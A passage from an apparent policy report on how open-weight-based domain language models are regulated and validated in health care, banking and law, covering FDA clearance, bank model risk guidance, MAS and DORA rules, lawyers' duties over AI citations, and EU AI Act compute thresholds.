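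If the product is a device, its manufacturer must submit the evidence. The manufacturer usually files a 510(k) to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through a longer review called De Novo. Google and EPFL do not have to submit anything for a product that another company builds on their weights. A consortium should decide which member will be the manufacturer before it designs its studies, since that member will have to defend them.

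The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment usually needs a review by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer submits the evidence and pays for the review. Hospitals may make devices for their own patients under lighter rules if nothing equivalent on the market meets the need, but they may not transfer those devices to another legal entity. This is a serious obstacle for a consortium, because a model that one hospital builds under the lighter rules becomes subject to the full rules when the hospital shares it with the other members.

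European buyers also have less public information. MyBusinessFuture, a German trade site, reports that the EU has no public database of AI-based devices, while the US has cleared 1,451 of them.

### Has the FDA cleared an open-weight language model?

There is no confirmed case of a cleared device built on an open-weight language model, but the FDA's records are too sparse to rule one out. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, found that only two clearance summaries had mentioned a "foundation model" by May 2026, both for imaging tools from Aidoc. A chest X-ray tool followed in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A foundation model that finds abnormalities in images need not be a language model. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain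 foundation models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

The closest case is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. But FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the company used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, both closed models, though it may have changed models since.

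UpDoc could pass because its language model handles only the conversation. The doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and conventional software calculates the dose from the doctor's rules. The language model can still do harm, for example by recording a glucose reading of 80 as 180, which would make the software calculate the dose from the wrong reading.

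The FDA's summary lists no clinical studies of UpDoc. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely. Devices without clinical studies are not unusual. MyBusinessFuture cites a review of 903 AI devices in which 24.1% had no clinical studies and only 2.4% had a randomised trial. FDA clearance is better evidence than a press release, but a hospital should still check what the manufacturer tested.

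### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each planned change, explains how it will make and test the change, and assesses the effect on risk. As the FDA told UpDoc in its clearance letter, a change consistent with the plan needs no new submission.

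UpDoc's plan allows changes such as adding newly approved insulins, more languages and new ways to enter glucose readings. Every automated test must pass, and imported readings must exactly match those entered by hand. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan does not list replacing the language model, so the company would have to assess that change separately and might need a new clearance.

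A builder with downloaded weights has an advantage here, because the provider of a rented closed model may change it without asking the builder. A consortium could propose to retrain its model every year on new guidelines. Its plan would state where the new data may come from, which secret prompts both the old and new versions must answer, and how large a rise in dangerous answers would block the update. UpDoc's clearance does not settle whether the FDA would accept such a plan for a model that writes the medical advice itself.

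### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA is still working out how to evaluate such models. In August, it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), and the comment period closed on October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and manufacturers do not have to follow it.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA would place each function on a grid by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only gives information. The manufacturer would then test the finished product, not just the model inside it, on up to ten abilities, including recognising an emergency, staying within the product's purpose, expressing uncertainty and calculating doses.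 Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a failure. The graders, human or AI, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

After these tests, the manufacturer would check the product in more realistic conditions. It could start by testing the product on old patient records, or by running it alongside normal care with its answers hidden from staff. Only some products would need a prospective trial. This sequence would test safety much better than an exam does, and a consortium could start using it now.

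The FDA proposes a "foundation model device master file" to address inherited risk. A base developer could give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures in health care and plans for updates, and manufacturers could refer to the file with permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove its own product safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Google could use such a file to give the FDA information about MedGemma that it does not want to publish. But the scheme would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose". The builder might also never see the file, and would then have to search for faults that the FDA already knew about.

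The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, rightly arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. But patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime. Monitoring also works only if somebody notices the errors, and in hospitals this usually falls to the hospital's own staff.

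### Evaluation outside device law

Other organisations evaluate or advise on medical AI, whether or not a product is a medical device. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a template for model cards. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with CHAI in September 2025. OpenAI's HealthBench and Stanford's MedHELM are widely used benchmarks.

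| | Who runs it | Who pays | Does it test safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI model card | CHAI writes the template; the developer fills it in | CHAI's members; the developer for its own tests | No, it reports the developer's results |
| Joint Commission guidance | Joint Commission and CHAI | The two organisations; hospitals for carrying it out | No, it covers how a hospital manages AI |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | OpenAI | Partly, along with knowledge and communication |
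| MedHELM | Stanford, with partners including Microsoft | Stanford and its partners | A little; most of it measures skill at clinical tasks |

The CHAI card uses the same headings for every product, which makes gaps easy for a buyer to spot, but a completed card does not mean that anyone has checked the answers. The Joint Commission's guidance goes further, recommending that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, check tools for bias, monitor them after installation and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance was voluntary when it came out, so a hospital could ignore it and keep its accreditation.

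HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for judging the answers, such as whether the model tells someone with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. Newer models are probably much better, so these scores don't show how well the models a hospital can buy today perform. OpenAI published the conversations and criteria, so a consortium can run the test on its own model, but a builder can also train on it. Hospitals should look at the separate scores for each theme, especially emergencies.

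MedHELM covers 121 clinical tasks, from writing notes to answering patients' messages, and a few of its tests measure racial bias and invented facts. In the results published in 2025, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 came first, winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. A win rate depends on the models being compared, so a model could beat all the others and still be wrong too often for use on a ward.

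### The end of a disclosure rule

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The facts include who paid for the tool, the data used to train it, how well it works and its known risks. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

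In October 2026, the federal health-technology office, ONC, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes this requirement from December 28. The rule also removes developers' duty to apply risk management to those tools, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule cut 14, but still dropped the AI disclosures.

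ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. That objection seems right, because a hospital can't compare a product with its stated performance without the statement. Many of these tools are also exempt from device law, so FDA oversight does not cover them. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 items into every purchase contract and asking for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power.

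### The dispute over local testing

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible. They told the FDA that companies that make generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers have the model, the test results and usually more specialist staff, and one good test could serve every hospital.

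But a developer's result may not hold at a particular hospital. A well-known example is a sepsis alert from Epic, the largest US supplier of health-record software. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Its AUC, which measures how well a test separates patients with a condition from those without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Without a local test, the hospital would have had no reason to doubt Epic's figures.

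Many hospitals do not run such tests. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, mostly from their health-record supplier. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had done so for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a careful study to a quick look at a few cases. The survey covered predictive models, whose outputs are much easier to score than a paragraph of advice from a language model.

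Some hospitals could not run a good test even with enough staff, because they see too few patients. Suppose a hospital wants to measure how many cases of a condition a model catches, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and expects the answer to be about 90%. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of admitted patients have the condition, the hospital needs the records of about 6,900 patients. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would take more than two years to collect them, and by then the builder would probably have replaced the model.

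A consortium can solve much of this by pooling cases. Ten hospitals of that size would have enough in about three months. They should still report each hospital's results separately, because the pooled average could look good even if different equipment or a different patient population made the model fail at one hospital. The small hospital's figures would be imprecise, but they could reveal a failure as large as the one in Michigan.

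Every hospital can also record when its staff overrule the model, which takes far less expertise than a study. Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance produced a useful record of this kind. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been right to pass some of those to a person, so the gap is not an error rate, but it is large enough that a hospital with similar figures should ask the builder to explain them.

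## Finance and law: independent validation and professional duty

Since 2011, large American banks have had official guidance on testing the models they buy, while many hospitals are still working out how to test theirs. Under the guidance, a bank should check an important model before using it, even if a supplier built it. Lawyers have no equivalent routine. No regulator approves a legal AI model before lawyers use it, and each lawyer is responsible for what reaches the client or the court.

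Finance and law therefore both leave much of the testing to the user. A bank's validators test the model itself, usually before anyone relies on it, while a lawyer checks individual answers.

### How a bank checks a model

The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, described a process called model risk management. US regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC, which insures deposits, issued the same text. The three regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the main steps of the process, which are easiest to follow with a conventional model, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

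The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. The regulators also want banks to consider risk across all their models, because models that share data or assumptions can fail together. Suppose a bank buys a fraud detector, a credit assistant and a customer chatbot from three suppliers who started from the same version of Qwen. A fault in that base model could affect all three, and the bank would see the connection only if its inventory listed each product's base model.

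The next step is to decide how closely to examine the model, based on how much money depends on its output and what the bank uses it for. A model that helps to set capital reserves needs closer examination than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch.

Validators then examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, which the guidance calls its conceptual soundness. They also compare its predictions with what actually happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default. Forty would be far more than chance could explain, unless a recession had hit all the borrowers at once.

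SR 11-7 said that validators should generally be people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was found valid. The new text still asks for "effective challenge" from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force a change. But it says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. This is sensible for a bank with a small technical staff, but it also makes it easier for the builders' close colleagues to validate the model.

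After approval, the bank keeps monitoring the model because customers and markets change. If performance falls too far, the bank adjusts the model or rebuilds it.

A bank that buys a model follows the same steps with less information. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. An outside party may do the validation. If the bank customises the model, it should document and evaluate the changes. Banks in a consortium could therefore share costs by hiring one outside team to validate the common model. Each member would then check only its own changes and uses.

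### The gap for generative models

These steps would suit language models well, but a footnote in the US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The OCC promised a public request for information on generative and agentic AI "in the near future" in its notice to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

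The exclusion does not excuse banks from testing. Generative tools remain subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to every bank, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners have begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

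On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued the most detailed federal document, a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic systems. The framework calls these systems "Super Intelligence", the term that a recent executive order uses for AI. Examiners are to consider how much harm a failure could do before they consider how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal notes.

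The framework includes testing, supplier risk and independent challenge among its sixteen components. It also suggests that a bank's inventory could record where a system came from, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The inventory would be a natural place to list the base model. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks and mostly describes what a bank "may" do. An American bank could deploy an open-base assistant without independent validation and break no specific federal rule on models, though an examiner might still object.

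Britain's rules have fewer gaps, which matters to HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest, the banks in Cosine's Lumen Sovereign coalition. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. The authority counts a system as a model even if its output is qualitative, so one that drafts credit reports can qualify. It also expects models to be validated independently. A bank employee who helps Cosine write its governance standards should therefore not validate Lumen Sovereign for the bank.

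### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, chose to cover every kind of AI in a single set of guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, as Tan (2026) explains in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Institutions are accountable for the AI in their services even when a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

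The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Singapore: MAS Consults on Proposed Guidelines* that, under the draft version, using an open-source model would not reduce an institution's accountability. Fintech News Singapore reported in *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* that institutions would also have to decide when fine-tuning or retraining had changed a model enough to need another validation. If a consortium released a new version every three months, each member bank could have to make that decision four times a year.

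Under the MAS guidelines, oversight and risk systems must be ready by October 2027 and controls over the AI life cycle by October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank cannot be fined simply for departing from the guidelines, but MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's overall risk, which gives a validator more leverage than the American guidance does.

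MAS has also worked with the industry on practical instructions through Project MindForge, which began with banks such as DBS, Citi and HSBC and with Google Cloud, Microsoft and Accenture, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge*. The first phase ended in May 2024 with a white paper on generative AI in banking, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In the second phase, 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced a risk management toolkit covering traditional, generative and agentic AI. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) reprints the statement in which MAS announced the toolkit in March.

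Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. More guidance is likely. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) describes a project on AI systems that act on their own. A new MAS institute for sharing AI practice also opened in November, according to *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* (Tan, 2026).

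This work gives the banks a common method but does not produce a shared model or a shared assessment of one. Each bank still has to run the tests itself. An earlier MAS review of bank practice, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), found banks running extra tests of third-party AI to compensate for what they could not learn from the supplier.

### FINOS and Europe's rules on suppliers

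The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a group of banks and technology firms within the Linux Foundation, publishes a free AI governance framework that pairs common risks with controls and that anyone can amend. One risk is that a company hosting a model may update it without warning, so that earlier validation no longer applies. FINOS recommends staying on one version of the model, which is easy for a bank that keeps its own copy of open weights.

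The framework also covers model tampering, poisoned training data and leaks of confidential information. A consortium could use it as a checklist in its contract with a builder, naming the party responsible for each control. But FINOS does not test or certify models, so a supplier that follows the framework still has to show that its controls work.

EU law is stricter about suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible when it buys technology services. The bank must keep a register of its suppliers, assess whether it depends too heavily on one of them, and plan how it would leave any supplier that supports an important function. Its contracts with those suppliers must give it the right to inspect and audit them. European supervisors can also examine suppliers they consider critical to the whole financial system.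 They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

DORA clearly covers a cloud company that hosts a domain model, and it should cover a builder that provides the model as a continuing service. It probably does not cover the base model's developer, because DORA concerns ongoing services, and a bank that downloads Llama or Qwen has not bought one. Although the bank can audit the host's data centre, it cannot demand to see how Alibaba chose Qwen's training data.

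Open weights make the exit plan easier because the bank can move the same model to another host if the current one fails or raises its prices. A consortium should give every member the right to keep a copy of the domain model's weights. Otherwise, members will still depend on a supplier, though a smaller one.

### When the training data is unknown

Bank validators rely heavily on testing models on past data. For example, a validator might test how well a credit model trained on loans up to 2021 predicts defaults in 2022. The test is fair only if the model had no information about 2022.

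If a bank gives a language model a company's accounts from early 2022 and asks whether the company will survive, the model's answer may draw on later news of the company's bankruptcy in its training data. Sarkar and Vafa demonstrated this problem in 2024. They gave Llama 2 transcripts of company earnings calls from late 2019 and asked it to predict the coming risks, and its answers sometimes mentioned Covid-19.

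Removing company names can reduce the benefit a model gets from hindsight, but it also changes what the test measures. Glasserman and Lin (2023) used GPT-3.5 to judge news headlines and simulated trades based on its judgements. The trades did better when the headlines had no company names, even in the period covered by the model's training data. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies interfered with its judgements, and that this effect was larger than the benefit of hindsight. Validators can therefore misread such results if they expect memory only to inflate scores.

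The same difficulty affects tests that do not involve forecasting. Suppose the model saw a share m of the test questions during training. Its measured score is

S = m·s₁ + (1 − m)·s₀

where s₁ is its score on questions it has seen and s₀ its score on new ones. The bank wants to know s₀. If the model scores 85% overall and gets every familiar question right, its score on new questions is 79% when m is 30%, but only 62.5% when m is 60%. Without the base model's training data, the validator doesn't know m and cannot calculate s₀ from the overall score.

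The validator can partly remedy this by using events that happened after the base developer released the model, or private records that never appeared online. Banks have an advantage with private records because they hold far more loan files than a start-up does. Recent events work for tasks with quick results, such as sorting complaints, but a five-year loan may take years to default, and by then the bank will probably have changed models.

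### FinGPT under a validator's eye

Yang, Liu and Wang introduced FinGPT, an open-source project of the AI4Finance Foundation, in 2023. One of its models, version 3.3, adds a small set of LoRA weights to the base version of Llama 2 13B. It labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral, and a trader could use the labels to decide what to buy. The project estimates that training took about 17 hours on one consumer graphics card and cost about $17.

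The makers tested the model on four sets of labelled news and social media posts. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, of between 0.64 and 0.90. On Financial PhraseBank, one of the four, FinGPT scored 0.88 and GPT-4 scored 0.83. FinGPT's score is strong for $17, but it may be inflated by earlier exposure to the test. Financial PhraseBank consists of sentences from news about companies listed in Helsinki and has been online since 2014, so the training data for Llama 2, FinGPT's base model, could have included the test sentences and their labels. Meta has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check.

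A bank's validator would want results on news published after Llama 2's release, taken from the feed the bank uses. The validator would also need to know which mistakes are expensive, since missing a profit warning can cost far more than mislabelling a routine announcement. Someone should test whether the label changes when a headline is reworded, and whether a rival could plant text that makes bad news look good. The published scores don't include results from any of these tests.

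It isn't clear which American rules would apply to FinGPT. It comes from a generative model, but it outputs one of three labels, much as an ordinary classifier does. A bank could argue that the April guidance excludes it. A cautious bank would validate it anyway, because a bad trade loses the same amount however the regulator classifies the model.

### What a lawyer has to check

Lawyers have professional rules instead of model guidance. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. A lawyer must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, keep client information confidential, and check citations and arguments before filing them. Senior lawyers must supervise how their staff use the tool. The opinion is advisory because the states write the binding rules, but most states' rules are close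 to the ABA's.

The duty of confidentiality matters especially to a consortium. The ABA says a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A group of law firms that wanted to train a shared model on their old files would face a similar problem with thousands of clients. The firms could not solve it with a contract among themselves, as banks can when they pool fraud data, because a law firm cannot waive confidentiality on its clients' behalf.

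How much checking the lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has validated the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate, reading every contract may be unnecessary. The ABA doesn't say how large that set should be. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or more than 100 bad summaries in a collection of 2,000 contracts.

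The opinion also allows that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general one, particularly if the lawyer has used it before. Experience with a tool is a better reason to trust it than the label "legal", since some legal models were among the worst performers in the TRIDENT tests of professional ethics. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The products have changed a great deal since, but the study is a reason to test a legal tool before checking its output less.

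Later statements have mostly repeated the lawyer's duty and added consequences. In June 2025, England's High Court considered two cases of false citations in *Ayinde v Haringey* and warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked. In the United States, a federal committee proposed a new rule of evidence in August 2025. A party that offered a machine's output as evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the method was reliable, as an expert must. The rule would require a kind of validation for evidence, but not for the tools lawyers use to write their arguments.

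### Sanctions for invented citations

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with AI-invented material. In November 2025 it listed 509 cases and was growing by several a day, fast enough to pass a thousand during 2026. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and some judges only issued a warning, so the total does not show how many lawyers were punished.

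*Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, shows how little it matters to a court which AI tool a lawyer uses. In May 2025, a court-appointed special master found that about nine of the 27 legal citations in a brief were wrong and that at least two of the cases did not exist. One of the lawyers had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision as well as Google's Gemini. The special master ordered the law firms to pay about $31,100. He did not need to find out which tool had made the errors, so the decision did not identify a fault for any of the developers to fix.

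Checking every citation is still necessary, because even rare errors add up. If a tool invents 1% of its citations and a brief contains 30, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

A lawyer can find an invented case in minutes by looking it up, but a case that the model left out is much harder to find. A lawyer who reads all 30 citations and confirms that each is real could still lose because the tool missed another case that overruled half of them. The duty to check the answer protects courts well against invented cases, but detecting omissions requires testing the tool on questions whose full answers an expert already knows.

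### The Vals AI tests

The company Vals AI has run such tests with law firms, including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips, which supplied realistic questions and answers. Its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks and included results for four products: Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Vals also gave the tasks to lawyers, who did not know they were part of a comparison. The table shows the lawyers' score and the best AI score for each task.

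| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Writing a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

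These results are almost two years old, and current tools may well beat the lawyers on all seven tasks. The human scores are still useful for judging a tool's error rate, since a rate of 20% is easier to accept if lawyers did no better on the same task. A hospital or utility that tests a domain model should also give some of the questions to its own staff.

The vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication, as LexisNexis did. A company that expects a bad score has a reason to withdraw, so the published results probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Bank validators do not have this problem, because a supplier that withdraws from a bank's validation loses the sale.

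A second Vals report, from October 2025, tested lawyers and AI products on legal research. The products were Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, which is a general product. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools but cited weaker sources. This comparison is more useful than another legal exam score to a lawyer deciding whether to pay for a domain product.

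### SaulLM under a lawyer's eye

SaulLM is one of the best-documented legal models built on an open base. Colombo and colleagues, from the start-up Equall and several European universities, released the first version in March 2024. They continued pretraining the raw version of Mistral 7B on 30 billion tokens of legal text, mostly in English. About 2% of the mix was general text to preserve the model's existing skills, compared with roughly a third in Thomson's. They then trained the model to follow instructions, and later released versions with 54 and 141 billion parameters.

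The makers tested how well the model predicted the text of new legal documents and how well it did on the law questions in MMLU and on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. The 7B instruction-tuned version scored 0.61 on their version of LegalBench, 11% better than the best other open model of its size. These tests were a reasonable way to show that legal training had improved legal skill, which was the makers' aim, but they are less useful to a lawyer preparing a filing.

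| | FinGPT 3.3 | SaulLM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 13B, raw pretrained | Mistral 7B, raw pretrained |
| What the makers tested | Labels for financial news and posts | Legal reasoning, law exam questions, prediction of legal text |
| What the user still has to test | Recent news from the bank's own feed, costly mistakes, planted text | Whether cited cases exist and are still good law, missed cases, confidentiality |
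| Who would normally do it | The bank's validators | Each lawyer, or the firm if it has the staff |

SaulLM was trained in early 2024 and does not account for cases that courts have overruled since, so anyone who builds a product on it must add retrieval from a current legal database, which then also has to be tested. A small firm is very unlikely to do this well, and a lawyer who works alone will in practice check the citations and hope that nothing is missing.

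### Who could build and test a shared model

Neither finance nor law has a clear example of a finished language model that a true consortium built on an open base. FinGPT is a research project, SaulLM came from a start-up and its academic partners, Thomson belongs to one publisher, and Lumen Sovereign is unfinished. In 2025, the payments network Swift and 13 banks tested a shared fraud detector that learned from all of them without moving their customers' data, but it did not start from an open language model.

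Competition and, in law, the duty of confidentiality probably discourage organisations from sharing tests, but neither prevents it. The law firms that worked with Vals wrote questions together without showing each other client files, and the MindForge banks agreed on how to manage AI while competing for the same customers. If these firms and banks also agreed to publish every supplier's score, including those of suppliers who would rather withdraw, a two-person law firm could see results that only a large bank can obtain today.

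## Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company or other body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A bank that validates someone else's model is acting as its user, but it can become legally responsible under the Act for a product built on that model.

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the finished products that contain models, so a consortium has to identify the provider of each. The provider of a new consortium model is usually the coordinator, but most domain training is too small to count as making a new model. The provider of the product is usually the company that sells it, or first puts it to use, under its own name.

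### The provider of a consortium's model

The Act's rules on models cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not covered, however much computation its training took.

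When a consortium has such a model developed and places it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though depending on the facts it may be the consortium itself. If EPRI released the Open Power AI Consortium's model as a new model under its own name, EPRI would probably be the provider, even though NVIDIA and Articul8 helped to develop it. The answer would be less clear if the model carried the consortium's name. A consortium whose members have signed only memoranda of understanding may have no staff or money of its own, so the members should agree in writing on who takes the role.

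Placing a model on the market does not require a sale. Free downloads count if they are part of a commercial activity, and so does copying the model onto a customer's servers. EPRI could therefore come under the EU rules by supplying a new model to RTE, the French grid operator.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

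### The one-third threshold

A consortium that further trains someone else's base model is a "downstream modifier". It becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the added training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

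The number of operations needed to train a large language model is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. The smaller number is the right one here, because the Commission's general method counts the operations that the training actually performs. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, so

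C ≈ 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

Using all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters would give 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would wrongly put the model above 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and applies stricter rules.

The threshold is a third of Maverick's training compute, or about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, which a builder would reach after training on 7.3 trillion more tokens. Domain training on 50 billion tokens would take 5.1 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.23% of the original compute, so the builder could repeat it more than 140 times and stay below the threshold.

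The threshold is much lower if the builder doesn't know how much computation went into the base model and cannot estimate it. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² operations. A builder training Maverick would reach this lower threshold after about 330 billion tokens, 22 times fewer than it would take to reach the normal one. For a base model with systemic risk, the lower threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

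SaulLM, the legal model built on Mistral 7B, would be safely below even the lower fallback. Its 30 billion tokens of continued pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. A larger project could exceed the fallback quickly, as the Commission's other formula shows:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed in use. Suppose a builder uses 500 H100 chips, which is in the range NVIDIA described for the power-industry model. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. Together they would perform about 2.1 × 10²² operations a day, passing the fallback threshold in less than two days but taking five weeks to reach Maverick's normal threshold. The builder therefore has a good reason to ask the base developer for its training figures.

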